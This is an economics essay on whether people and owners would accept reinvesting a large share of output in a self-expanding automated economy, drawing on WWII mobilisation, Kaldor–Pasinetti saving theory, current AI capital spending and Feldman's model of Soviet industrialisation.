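The American income tax spread quickly to people who had never paid it. The number of returns showing taxable income rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 1940 to 7.9 million in fiscal 1941, before the United States entered the war, according to Tax Notes (2022). The number rose partly because Congress had lowered the exemptions and partly because incomes were rising.

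Most Americans accepted the wartime income tax as fair. Gallup's *Fewer Americans Now View Their Income Taxes as Fair* (2013) reports that from 1943 to 1945 an average of 87 per cent of people polled considered that year's income tax fair. In 1946 the average was 61 per cent, although Congress had just cut tax rates. Polls of the 1940s were less representative than modern ones, but a drop of 26 points within about a year is too large to dismiss. It suggests that people had judged the tax largely by what it paid for.

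A smaller change after 2001 fits the same pattern. Gallup's *Views of Income Taxes Among Most Positive Since 1956* reports that 45 to 51 per cent of Americans called their income tax fair between 1997 and 2001. The figure rose to 58 per cent in early 2002, after the war in Afghanistan began, and to 64 per cent in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. Tax cuts in those years probably explain some of the increase. The increase also does not show that people would have accepted a heavy burden, since nobody asked them to.

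*Taking war talk in stride is nothing new for Americans* (2002) cites a 1945 Gallup poll in which 64 per cent of respondents said they had not had to make any real sacrifice for the Second World War. This fits the official figures, in which household consumption was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1940. The American polls therefore show that people consented to forgo a rise in consumption while the country was in danger, but they provide little evidence about whether people would accept a fall of a third.

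Consent had limits in the workplace too. Union leaders promised in December 1941 not to call strikes and generally kept their word, but workers often struck without their approval. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14,781 work stoppages between Pearl Harbor and the middle of August 1945, and the yearly number rose from 2,988 in 1942 to 4,956 in 1944. Most were small and short. In 1943, the worst year for lost time, strikes took up only 0.15 per cent of available working time, and coal miners accounted for more than two thirds of the time lost, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1943* (1944). Workers were clearly willing to defend their pay during the war, but the way they did so reduced war output very little.

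### Rivalry between states

Without a war, the likeliest source of a comparable motive is rivalry between states. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries of equal size, each with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first country produces about twice as much as the second. In general, if the countries reinvest shares s₁ and s₂, their outputs differ after t years by a factor of

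e^((s₁ − s₂) × A × t)

No country could really reinvest everything, so smaller gaps are more relevant. The table shows how far ahead the thriftier country gets if A is 0.8.

| Gap in reinvestment share | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 2.2 times | 7.4 times | 55 times |
| 20 points | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 points | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

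If a government reinvested 40 per cent and its rival reinvested 60, the rival would be twice its size in a little over four years. That is long enough to notice and respond, but much less time than great powers have usually had. If A were 0.1, even a 50-point gap would take about 14 years to have the same effect, and the rivalry would look more like ordinary economic competition.

Governments care about industrial size because it can become military power. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no workers to make its weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could outgun a much larger one. He also doubts that governments could agree to hold back, because they would have to stop every other country from building or importing the robots.

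If both rivals raise their reinvestment shares equally, neither gains on the other. Each may still have a good reason to continue, since stopping alone would mean falling behind. But citizens who had been asked to postpone consumption so that their country could pull ahead would see that it had not, and would be asked to wait longer.

Some governments might accept a loss for the sake of lasting dominance. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that growth would accelerate as economies got larger, so a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could keep increasing its lead. To do so it might have to stop trading with the others, which he imagines could temporarily cut output to a third. If the economy were doubling every year or faster, he thinks a government might consider that a minor loss because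 output would soon recover.

The sacrifice in his example comes from giving up trade rather than from saving more, but the same logic applies because fast growth shortens the wait. He is much less sure that a country would manage it. Rivals could copy new technology, and American companies would want to sell it to them. Many Americans would also dislike a policy that excluded other democracies and made them and everyone else poorer. He thinks dominance is more likely to come from a bloc of democracies uniting against authoritarian states, or from a small group seizing power in a coup, which would not require public consent.

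### Weapons do not compound

Rivalry is an uncertain motive for reinvestment because frightened governments also buy weapons. Suppose two equal countries have an A of 0.8 and each consumes half of its output. The first reinvests the other half, while the second reinvests 30 per cent and spends 20 per cent on weapons. After two years the first country produces 38 per cent more than the second but has no weapons, while the second has a stock worth about half a year of its initial output. If the first country then stops growing and spends half of its output on weapons, it needs about another eight months to match the second's stock.

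During those two years and eight months, the second country could attack. A government should therefore build factories first if it expects a war in ten years, but weapons if it expects one next spring. Most countries in the Second World War faced the more immediate threat. The American government did pay for new plants early on, but they were a small part of its spending. The danger that made people willing to give up so much also meant that most of it went to fighting the war rather than expanding production. If American leaders had proposed in 1942 to put 40 per cent of output into machine tools and power plants for use in the 1950s, people would surely have been less willing to make the sacrifice.

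The Cold War, a long rivalry short of open war, is a closer comparison, and it took a much smaller share of output. At its height in the late 1950s, the United States spent roughly a tenth of its GDP on the military, although its rival had nuclear weapons and a hostile ideology. Rivals with automated economies would have a stronger reason to grow, since they could fall behind much faster. Still, the Cold War suggests that fear of a rival is not enough by itself to bring the share of output given up near one half.

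### What people think of rapid AI development

A government that wanted to invoke such a rivalry would start with a public that has little enthusiasm for AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on competition with China, asked about speed more directly in the spring of 2025. They gave about 3,100 American adults a choice between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Yet 79 per cent of the same sample thought it important for the United States to have more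 advanced AI than other countries.

People support the goal more than they support the buildings it requires. In a poll of about 3,700 registered voters that the news site Heatmap commissioned in August 2025, 44 per cent said they would support a data centre near where they lived, and nearly as many opposed one.

These answers are poor evidence about a future automated economy. People were judging chatbots and data centers, not machines that could double output every year or two, and nobody asked them whether they would consume less so that the country could build more. Opinion could also change quickly after a shock. Many Americans opposed entering the Second World War until Japan attacked, but a foreign country's higher growth rate is a much less visible danger than an attack. Support can also fade. According to Gallup, Americans at first backed the wars in Korea and Vietnam but turned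 against them after military setbacks.

### If consumption does not fall

One reply is that a reinvestment drive would need no such mandate, because a productive economy could hold consumption constant and still reinvest half its output within a few years. The reply is largely right about the size of the sacrifice, and the 1945 Gallup poll supports it.

But people would have to accept construction near their homes as well as a pause in consumption. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up a fifth of output, so there would be new plants, mines and power lines in many places. People nearby would bear the noise and the loss of land, while the gains would go to owners and consumers elsewhere. Local refusals might only move the work, since Binder expects that if one American state bans the robots, a neighbouring state will take them and collect the profits. A neighbouring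 state is less likely to do so if people in most states object to construction near them, and a company might then be unable to find a site even if a national majority favours growth.

Electricity would be a source of conflict early on, because energy output is slow to expand and factories would compete with households for it. A government could protect households with price controls or a reserved supply, though this would slow growth somewhat. Disputes over pollution would be harder to settle within one country. If the expansion ran on coal, much of the damage would fall on foreigners and on people not yet born, who could not consent or refuse.

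Jobs would probably cause the deepest conflict. The war effort gave work to nearly everyone who wanted it, and the people who accepted shortages often had more money than ever. Under full automation, by contrast, everyone who lived on wages could lose their income even if total consumption stayed constant, unless owners or the state made up the loss. This might not happen immediately, since Binder thinks the boom could draw more people into factories in its first years. Those workers would be helping to build their own replacements, and would have good reason to ask for guarantees before the work was finished.

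Such guarantees would have to be credible for decades. Levi argues that people must believe the government will keep its promises, and cites research suggesting that trust becomes more brittle as expectations rise. Leaders who promised a tenfold increase in living standards would set very high expectations. They would also have to show that the owners of the machines were paying their share, just as governments in the 1940s taxed war profits.

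A wartime government had a practical reason to care whether people thought its demands were fair, because it needed them to pay taxes, work in factories and fight. Binder worries that a fully automated state would need none of this and could ignore its citizens, as some rulers with oil revenues already do. Such a state might reinvest half of its output for as long as it liked without the kind of consent that the Allied governments had to win.

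## State compulsion and private incentives to reinvest

Most Americans supported the war effort, but their government also compelled them to make sacrifices. It banned some goods, rationed others, drafted millions of men and raised taxes. If a country could devote 40 per cent of its output to war only through such compulsion, private owners might never choose to reinvest as much. But if the share rose mainly because war production was profitable, an automated economy might need little compulsion.

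### The ban on civilian cars

In 1939 the car industry used 18 per cent of America's steel and 80 per cent of its rubber, according to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*. In 1941, while the government was trying to rearm, the industry was heading for its best year since 1929. Defence orders had given people jobs and money, which they spent on products that needed the same metals as tanks.

Few car companies wanted to switch to making weapons. Christopher Tassava, a historian, explains that executives feared losing customers to any competitor that kept making cars. A company might have been willing to convert if all the others did too. Higher prices for aircraft would have weakened this fear gradually, whereas a ban on car production that applied to every company removed it at once.

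The government announced cuts in car production in August 1941 and froze sales on 1 January 1942. Later that month Donald Nelson, head of the new War Production Board, ordered companies to stop making cars and light trucks "regardless of existing contracts", according to a newspaper report from the time, *War Industries*. The last cars left the production lines in February. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* reports that officials kept about 520,000 vehicles for drivers they considered essential, and that 30,000 remained in April 1944. Officials had therefore released fewer than 20,000 a month. Before the war Americans bought about 275,000 cars a month, according to figures from San Jose State University.

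If the government had relied on prices alone, it would have had to bid up steel and rubber until hardly any family would buy a new car. Prices would have had to rise a great deal because incomes were rising, and much of the extra money would have gone to the owners of steel mills. Even with the ban, car companies began to contribute substantially to aircraft production only in 1943, by Tassava's account.

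By contrast, a car company in an automated economy would want to be the first to switch to making robots if they were more profitable than cars.

### Dividing up the metals

In the first half of 1942 the armed forces and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the country had ever produced in a year. *Defensive War*, part of an official history the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, describes the resulting confusion. Each contract carried a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But officials gave out so many top ratings that a rating became little more than a "hunting license" for materials. Locomotive plants began making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more.

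Prices normally settle such conflicts because some buyers drop out as steel becomes more expensive. The armed forces had almost unlimited budgets in 1942, so higher prices would have done little to deter them. Somebody therefore had to decide whether the next ton of steel should go into a destroyer or a landing craft.

The War Production Board eventually did this through the Controlled Materials Plan. Every quarter the board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided the metal among seven government agencies. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed numbered allotments on to their suppliers. Anyone who cheated could be sent to prison for a year.

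Many historians have credited the plan with the huge increase in munitions output between 1942 and 1943. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) shows that the plan came too late to explain that increase. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak, and copper production had just started to fall. The plan was also less ambitious than its predecessor, under which officials in Washington tried to set the supplies of some 30,000 plants one by one.

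Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush. Once companies and workers saw what the government would pay, they hurried into war production. After-tax corporate profits rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942, and newcomers such as Henry Kaiser moved into shipbuilding, steel and aircraft.

This is a convincing account of why output rose so fast, but it does not show that the government could have done without compulsion. The main bans on civilian goods came in 1942, well before output peaked. According to *Defensive War*, companies were eager for war work partly because the bans were disrupting their normal business. The rush for war contracts also depended on a single customer, the government, which paid with taxes and borrowed money. Profits helped determine which companies made the bombers and how quickly, but the government decided that two fifths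 of output would go to the war.

### Taxes, price control and rationing

The government had to stop households from buying the resources it wanted for itself, and it did this partly through taxes. Tassava reports that the number of Americans who owed federal tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million by 1945, and that taxes covered 45 per cent of the cost of the war. The government borrowed the rest, which left households with plenty of money and little to spend it on.

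Without controls, people would have bid up prices until their money bought only what was available. Inflation would have freed the same resources for the war, mostly at the expense of people whose incomes lagged behind prices. In April 1942 the government ordered shops to charge no more than they had in March. Consumer prices, which had been rising at an annual rate of 10.3 per cent, then rose by 3.5 per cent a year until June 1946. When most controls lapsed, prices rose at an annual rate of 28 per cent over the next six months, because the controls had only postponed part of the inflation.

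At controlled prices, scarce goods would have gone to whoever reached the shops first, so the government also rationed them. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) describes how this worked for food. From March 1943 every person, including babies, received 48 points a month for canned and processed foods, and scarcer foods required more points. The points were in effect a second currency. They gave poor families a share of food that they would not have got if prices alone had allocated it, but they did not increase the supply.

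Officials sometimes found cheaper ways to use prices. They paid copper companies the ordinary price for a fixed quota and a premium of 17 cents a pound for anything beyond it. In 1943 the premiums cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the price of all copper instead would have cost an extra $138 million. A government that wanted more turbines or chips for an automated economy could use the same method if it could tell which output was really additional.

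### Conscription and the direction of labour

The United States drafted about 10 million men. To attract that many volunteers while factories were offering good wages, it would have had to pay far more than the 50 dollars a month that a private earned from 1942. The draft was in effect a tax on young men, and because the national accounts do not record it, the American war share of 42 per cent understates the real burden. Even the draft had uncertain political support before Pearl Harbor. In August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep conscripts in service for longer than a year, according to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, another chapter of the official history.

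Civilian workers mostly chose jobs based on wages. The War Manpower Commission, the agency responsible for them, had no power to draft them, assign them to jobs or punish them. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress never passed one.

Britain went much further. From May 1940 the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, could direct anyone to do any job. From 1941 workers in essential industries needed permission to leave, and at the end of that year the government began conscripting unmarried women in their twenties. Two years later it started choosing one conscript in ten by lot to work in the coal mines. Bevin preferred persuasion and used his powers sparingly, but workers knew he had them.

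One reason for the difference is that the United States still had 8 million unemployed people in 1940, whom good wages could draw into war work. Britain had fewer unemployed people and devoted a larger share of its output to the war, so it had to take more workers from existing jobs. An automated economy would not need to direct workers, because owners decide where their machines are used.

### Factories that companies would not build

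American companies entered the war remembering the idle factories of the Depression. In October 1941, officials ordered an expansion of steel capacity by 10 million tons a year, but the industry resisted because it feared being left with too many mills. Only a price high enough to repay the cost of a mill within a few years would have overcome this fear, so it was cheaper for the government to take the risk and pay for the plants itself. Critics thought Alcoa, the largest aluminium producer, had expanded too slowly before the war. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that it built new plants quickly once the government offered good profits at little risk, and that production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

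The government soon had to hold back construction as well. In March 1942 planners at the War Production Board warned that the country was building more factories than it could use. In April the Board banned further expansion without its approval, though it automatically approved projects the armed forces had requested. A committee then tried to cancel plants that could not open by mid-1943. Companies started far fewer projects in the second half of 1942, although the official historians attribute this more to shortages and persuasion than to orders.

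Planners had good reason to do this, since steel tied up in an unfinished factory could not be used for weapons. But it meant that the wartime state used its powers partly to limit investment in future capacity, which a self-expanding economy would need. The controls show that a government can quickly move resources to a use it has chosen, but they give little evidence about whether it would choose growth.

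### Saving out of capital income

Private owners could reinvest a large part of output without any orders if they received most of the income and saved much of it. In the 1950s and 1960s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti built theories of growth on the idea that people save more out of profits than out of wages. If owners receive the capital share of income, then

total saving = capital share × owners' saving rate + (1 − capital share) × others' saving rate

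Suppose that owners save 60 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 5 per cent. If capital's share of income is 40 per cent, total saving is 27 per cent of income. If that share rises to 95 per cent, total saving rises to 57 per cent, well above the American war share. Saving rises because more of the income goes to owners, while each group's saving rate stays the same.

Trammell and Korinek arrive at a capital share of 95 per cent for a fully automated economy in which land receives the other 5. That 5 per cent would go to landowners rather than workers, which might raise saving slightly.

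Kaldor read the equation in the other direction, assuming that businesses decide how much to invest and that profits then adjust until saving matches. If businesses invest 27 per cent of output in the example, profits must come to 40 per cent. Under full automation, technology would largely fix the capital share, so it makes more sense to start from that share. But Kaldor's version is a useful reminder that owners may want to save, yet no robots get built unless some business wants to invest.

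Pasinetti pointed out that workers who save also become owners and earn profits. Taking the growth rate as given, he showed that the long-run rate of profit, the yearly return on capital, depends on how much the pure capitalists save and not on how much workers save. In an automated economy technology would fix the rate of profit instead, so by the same relation long-run growth would depend on how much the thriftiest owners save. Suppose, for example, that everyone lives on income from machines and that A, the net output-capital ratio, is 0.6. Half of the machines belong to people who save 60 per cent of their income and half to people who save 5 per cent, so total saving starts at 32.5 per cent of income. The thrifty group's stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.36 a year and the other group's at 0.03. After five years the thrifty group owns 84 per cent of the machines and total saving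 is 51 per cent. After ten years it owns 96 per cent and total saving is 58 per cent.

A minority of patient owners would therefore be enough for high reinvestment if everyone else let them keep what they built, but wealth would become extremely concentrated.

### Taxing the owners

People without machines would have good reason to object. Suppose the capital share is 95 per cent and the government taxes 40 per cent of capital income and pays it out to everyone else. Owners keep 57 per cent of national income and save 34 percentage points of that, while the others receive 43 per cent and save 2 points. Total saving falls from 57 to about 36 per cent of national income, and the economy takes 3.2 years to double instead of 2.0.

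The people who receive the money could still consume almost nine times as much at the start as they could without the tax, and faster growth in the untaxed economy would take 17 years to make up the difference. Anyone who expects voters to leave capital untaxed for the sake of growth has to explain why they would wait that long.

The government could reduce the conflict by putting the tax revenue into a public fund that owns machines. If the fund reinvested 60 per cent of its yearly revenue and paid out the rest, the others would receive less at first, but after about six years they would consume more than they would with the cash payments.

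| Policy | Total saving | Others' share of income at the start | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 57% | 5% | 0.34 |
| 40% tax, all paid out | 36% | 43% | 0.22 |
| 40% tax, fund reinvests 60% of it | 58% | 20% | 0.35 |

The fund would be a mild form of compulsion, since it would save on behalf of people who might prefer to spend. Politicians would also have to resist spending the fund's money before every election. But redistribution by itself need not lower reinvestment much. The effect depends on how much of the money the recipients, or a fund acting for them, put back into machines.

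### Whether owners would save so much

The figure of 60 per cent is an assumption, and American data suggest a lower one. Private investment was 18 per cent of GDP in 2024. If owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income and everyone else saves 5 per cent of theirs, owners would have to save 37.5 per cent of their income to pay for this investment. If the owners' share of income rose to 95 per cent and saving rates stayed the same, total saving would be only 36 per cent of income. Even that overstates how much owners would put into expansion, because foreigners finance part of American investment and most of it replaces worn-out capital.

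Saving also depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues (2018), who stress that people living mainly on wages currently save less than people living mainly on capital. Other economists have modelled economies in which retired people hold most of the capital and want to spend soon. If half of the capital in the example belonged to retired people who spent all their income, total saving would be 29 per cent instead of 57. The capital of thriftier owners would outgrow theirs, as in the example with two groups of owners, but this would take several years.

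On the other hand, today's owners have never had the chance to earn 60 per cent a year on such a scale. At that return, the Ramsey rule implies that moderately impatient owners would save more than half their income. Most would not have to decide each year to reinvest, because companies can keep their profits and invest them. Shareholders usually accept this when they expect the investment to pay off.

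### How much companies now invest in AI

The current AI boom is a small test of how much owners will reinvest when they expect very high returns. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
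| Percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Percentage of US private fixed investment | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

Their June forecast for 2026 may be somewhat low. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the five companies' spending for the year at up to $828 billion, or about 2.6 per cent of GDP.

These percentages are rough because they compare worldwide spending with American output and include spending on things like Amazon's delivery warehouses. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about three quarters of the spending planned for 2026 was directly for AI. The total also leaves out smaller builders of data centres, which Wachter and Wachter estimate spent another $38 billion in 2025.

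By either measure the boom is large for a single technology, and it has passed the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP. But the American war share was about 16 times as large as the current boom's share. The war share also rose by more than 30 percentage points in two years, while these companies' spending has risen by less than two points since 2024. Total investment has probably risen by even less, because companies have been cutting back elsewhere. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that business investment in equipment would have fallen without AI.

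The comparison is a little unfair to private investors, since AI systems cannot yet run factories that reproduce themselves. But it does show that investors have so far committed only a few per cent of output on the promise of such systems.

### Where the money comes from

The large technology companies used to pay for their data centres mostly out of profits, much like the thrifty owners in Kaldor's theory. By December 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc, they were increasingly borrowing because their spending was outgrowing their remaining cash. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026. Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. In October 2026 the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reported that the companies were also selling shares and signing large deals with outside firms for building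 and using data centres.

Managers can reinvest profits on their own authority as long as shareholders don't revolt, but they can borrow only if lenders trust them. A company whose investment grows faster than its profits therefore depends increasingly on other people's savings. The wartime government also relied heavily on borrowing, but it could raise taxes to repay its debts, and the central bank helped by keeping interest rates low.

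In a self-expanding economy, owners would need outside money mainly at the start. With A at 0.6, each machine would earn back its cost in less than two years, and owners could buy later machines with the profits from earlier ones. Today's AI companies do not yet earn such returns.

### When investors lose confidence

Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level to justify the spending expected for 2027. They assume that managers invest only what they expect to be worthwhile, so the figure is what managers would have to believe, and they could be wrong.

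In the autumn of 2026, investors' worries about the spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology firms, by about $1 trillion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Alphabet alone lost almost $500 billion in market value after announcing its results, according to InternetUA.

The companies hardly changed their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft did lower its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers delivered late. A bad month on the stock market evidently doesn't stop a build-out, but several years of poor returns probably would, as they did for telecommunications companies after 2000.

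An automated economy would be more exposed to a loss of confidence in one respect, because its machine makers would sell mostly to buyers who wanted to make more machines. If owners cut reinvestment from 57 to 20 per cent of output, orders for new machines would fall by almost two thirds. Many factories could not switch quickly to consumer goods and would stand idle, which would lower profits and seem to justify the loss of confidence. This is the danger in Kaldor's version of the equation, where saving does not automatically turn into investment.

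Tank makers in 1943 did not have this problem, because the government would buy their tanks whatever anyone thought of the commercial prospects. A state could give robot makers similar security by promising to buy unsold machines, but it would bear the loss if the pessimists were right.

### Government powers to speed up or limit a build-out

The American government kept some of its wartime methods. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the president to put government orders first, allocate scarce materials and help pay for new capacity. But when Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president could probably move a military data centre to the front of the queue for transformers much more easily than take over the companies that make them.

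Recent American policy has relied more on incentives. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $100 billion on servers can therefore save up to $21 billion in tax in the first year, rather than over several years. That month President Trump also ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. In August the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in return for money it had already promised as grants. The Intel deal is closer to the war plants of the 1940s, since the public owns part of what it pays for.

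These measures make investment more profitable but don't force anyone to invest, so their effect depends on whether investors already want to build. A tax deduction, for example, is worth little to a company that expects no profits.

Authorities can also slow or block construction. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. In Ireland, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2022 because the local network was short of capacity. A single city can only push construction elsewhere, but a country that controls its electricity grid can slow it across a whole region without passing any law about AI.

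A government could stop a build-out faster than it could start one. In 1942 the US government ended car production in less than two months, but the car companies needed about a year to add much to the supply of aircraft. An automated economy would depend on permits, power lines and specialised parts, any of which a government could withhold. In the untaxed example with A at 0.6, halting all growth for one year would leave output in every later year 29 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Owners would lobby hard against such a pause, while people with no share in the machines would have much less reason to mind.

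## Peacetime economies that invested a large share for decades

In peacetime, several countries have invested a third or more of their output in factories, power plants, roads and housing, some of them for decades. They are a better guide than the war to whether a self-expanding automated economy could keep up a high reinvestment share, although they all depended on human workers.

### The highest shares on record

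No large economy appears to have invested more than half of its output for a decade. China has come closest. According to CEIC's *China Investment*, China's gross investment peaked at 46.6 per cent of GDP in 2011 and was still 40.5 per cent in 2024. It has exceeded 40 per cent for about two decades, so China has sustained roughly the American wartime share for several times as long as the war lasted.

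The table shows how far four economies raised their investment shares. The Soviet and Japanese figures come from Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001), and the Singapore figures come from Marginal Revolution's *What happened to Alywn Young's Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast?* (2012).

| Economy | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% (1962) | 46.6% (2011) |
| Singapore | 9% (1960) | 43% (1984) |
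| Japan | 17% (1950) | 38% (1989) |
| Soviet Union | 8% (1928) | 35% (1989) |

These are gross shares. If replacing worn-out capital took 15 per cent of GDP, China's peak would come to about 37 per cent of net output. A few small countries have invested more than half of their output for some years, such as Bhutan while it was building dams largely with Indian money, but much of that investment came out of other countries' output.

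Military shares of output that lasted for decades have been much lower than those of 1943. The CIA eventually concluded that Soviet defence spending rose from 12 per cent of GDP in the late 1960s to 16 per cent in the early 1980s. Israel spent a fifth or more for about a decade after the 1973 war, with a great deal of American aid. Outside estimates for North Korea are around a quarter, though nobody can check them. Countries have therefore sustained investment shares about twice as high as the heaviest lasting military burdens, probably because investment, unlike military spending, usually makes people richer.

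### Feldman's plan to reinvest first

A mathematical theory of reinvesting first and consuming later dates from 1928, when the Soviet Union was starting its first five-year plan. Grigory Feldman of the state planning commission asked how fast consumption could grow in a closed economy. His article *National Income and Its Growth* divides the economy into two sectors. One makes consumer goods and everything needed to maintain their current supply. The other makes the additional capital that allows either sector to expand.

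If both sectors grow at the same rate, then

growth rate = A × (capital in the capital-goods sector / all capital)

where A is the yearly output per unit of capital in the capital-goods sector. In one of Feldman's examples A is 0.485. If the capital-goods sector has one unit of capital for every five in the consumer sector, the economy grows by 8.1 per cent a year. If it has one for every two, growth doubles to 16.2 per cent. With two units for every one, growth would be about 32 per cent, and however large the sector becomes, growth can never exceed 48.5 per cent. Feldman thought there was little point in going beyond two to one.

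Feldman's upper limit is the maximum self-reproduction rate. If capital is equally productive in both sectors, the capital-goods sector's part of the capital stock equals the reinvestment share, and his formula becomes growth = s × A. Unlike the simple model, Feldman's does not allow a society to turn consumer goods into machines. He pointed out that nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom, so the planner can only decide which sector gets new capital goods.

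Suppose a tenth of all capital is in the capital-goods sector at first and A is 0.6. The table shows consumption under three choices, starting from 100.

| New capital goods used to make more capital goods | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 135 | 182 |
| 50% | 109 | 139 | 312 |
| 90% | 102 | 117 | 372 |

Consumption never falls, because the weaving mills keep running, but it grows more slowly for a while. A society that chooses 50 per cent catches up with one that chooses 10 per cent after 4.3 years, and one that chooses 90 per cent catches up after 7. Feldman accepted production for its own sake only as a temporary way to make consumption grow faster later.

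He also assumed that labour would be available "in any quantity and composition". This was roughly true of the Soviet Union in 1928, when the countryside had far more people than its farms needed. It stopped being true within a few decades, but would be true again in an economy that built its own workers.

Hagemann (2022), in *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth*, describes how the model later attracted new interest outside the Soviet Union, once countries such as India took up development planning.

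### Whether Soviet investment paid

The Soviet government did roughly what Feldman recommended. Allen estimates that the share of capital goods used to make more capital goods rose from 7 per cent in the 1920s to 23 per cent by the middle of the 1930s. Investment rose from 8 per cent of output in 1928 to more than 20 per cent. The state obtained this saving mainly by deciding what factories made. Households cannot consume girders made for new steel mills, whatever their wages. The state also forced farmers into collective farms and then took their grain at low prices.

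Allen built a model of the Soviet economy to separate the effects of these policies. The table starts from the policies least like Stalin's and adds one change at a time. The capital stock outside farming was 136 billion rubles in 1928.

| Simulated policy | Capital stock in 1939 (billion rubles) |
|---|---|
| 7% of capital goods reinvested, firms hire only workers who pay their way | 163 |
| 23% reinvested | 259 |
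| Output targets and easy credit, so that firms hire everyone | 318 |
| Collective farms | 344 |

The actual figure was 345. A model built to reproduce the 1930s ought to come close, so the match is not strong evidence that the breakdown is right. If the breakdown is right, heavy industry and full employment accounted for almost all of the increase, and collectivisation, which led to a famine that killed millions, added only 8 per cent to the capital stock.

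Allen also argues that the strategy benefited consumers within a decade. Older estimates showed no increase in consumption per person in the 1930s, but he estimates that it rose by a quarter, mostly for people who lived in cities or moved to them. In his simulations, reinvesting more of the capital goods raised consumption per person by 1940, as Feldman had promised.

In *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), Anton Cheremukhin and three colleagues compare the Soviet economy of 1928 to 1940 with Tsarist Russia from 1885 to 1913. They find that Russia failed to industrialise before the First World War mainly because monopolies and barriers to entry held back its industry. Soviet policy overcame those barriers, but productivity did badly in both farming and industry. In an earlier version of the work, they estimated that Stalin's policies left people worse off by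 the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent afterwards. They put the lifetime loss for someone born in 1928 at about 1 per cent, not counting the terror.

Cheremukhin and his colleagues disagree with Allen mostly about what would have happened otherwise. Allen compares the Soviet Union with countries that were equally poor in 1928, and it outgrew all of them except Japan. They compare it with a Russia that continued on its Tsarist path. Allen dismisses such claims about Tsarist growth as speculation without a model, which was fair in 2001, but his critics have since supplied one. Forced investment doesn't look worthwhile for the adults of 1928 in either account. Even in Allen's, farmers bore much of the burden while people in the cities received the gains.

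Later Soviet generations did better. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov, 2006) finds that output per worker grew by 6 per cent a year in the 1950s, twice as fast as in the 1930s. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2006) uses records of infant mortality and height, because Soviet output statistics reveal little about how people lived. Both measures improved quickly from about 1940 to the late 1960s, but average height rose little after that.

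### Why Soviet investment stopped paying

After 1970 the Soviet Union kept investing a rising share of its output, but its growth kept slowing. The table shows yearly growth in per cent, from figures that Allen reproduces. The productivity figures account for land as well as labour and capital.

| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
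| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

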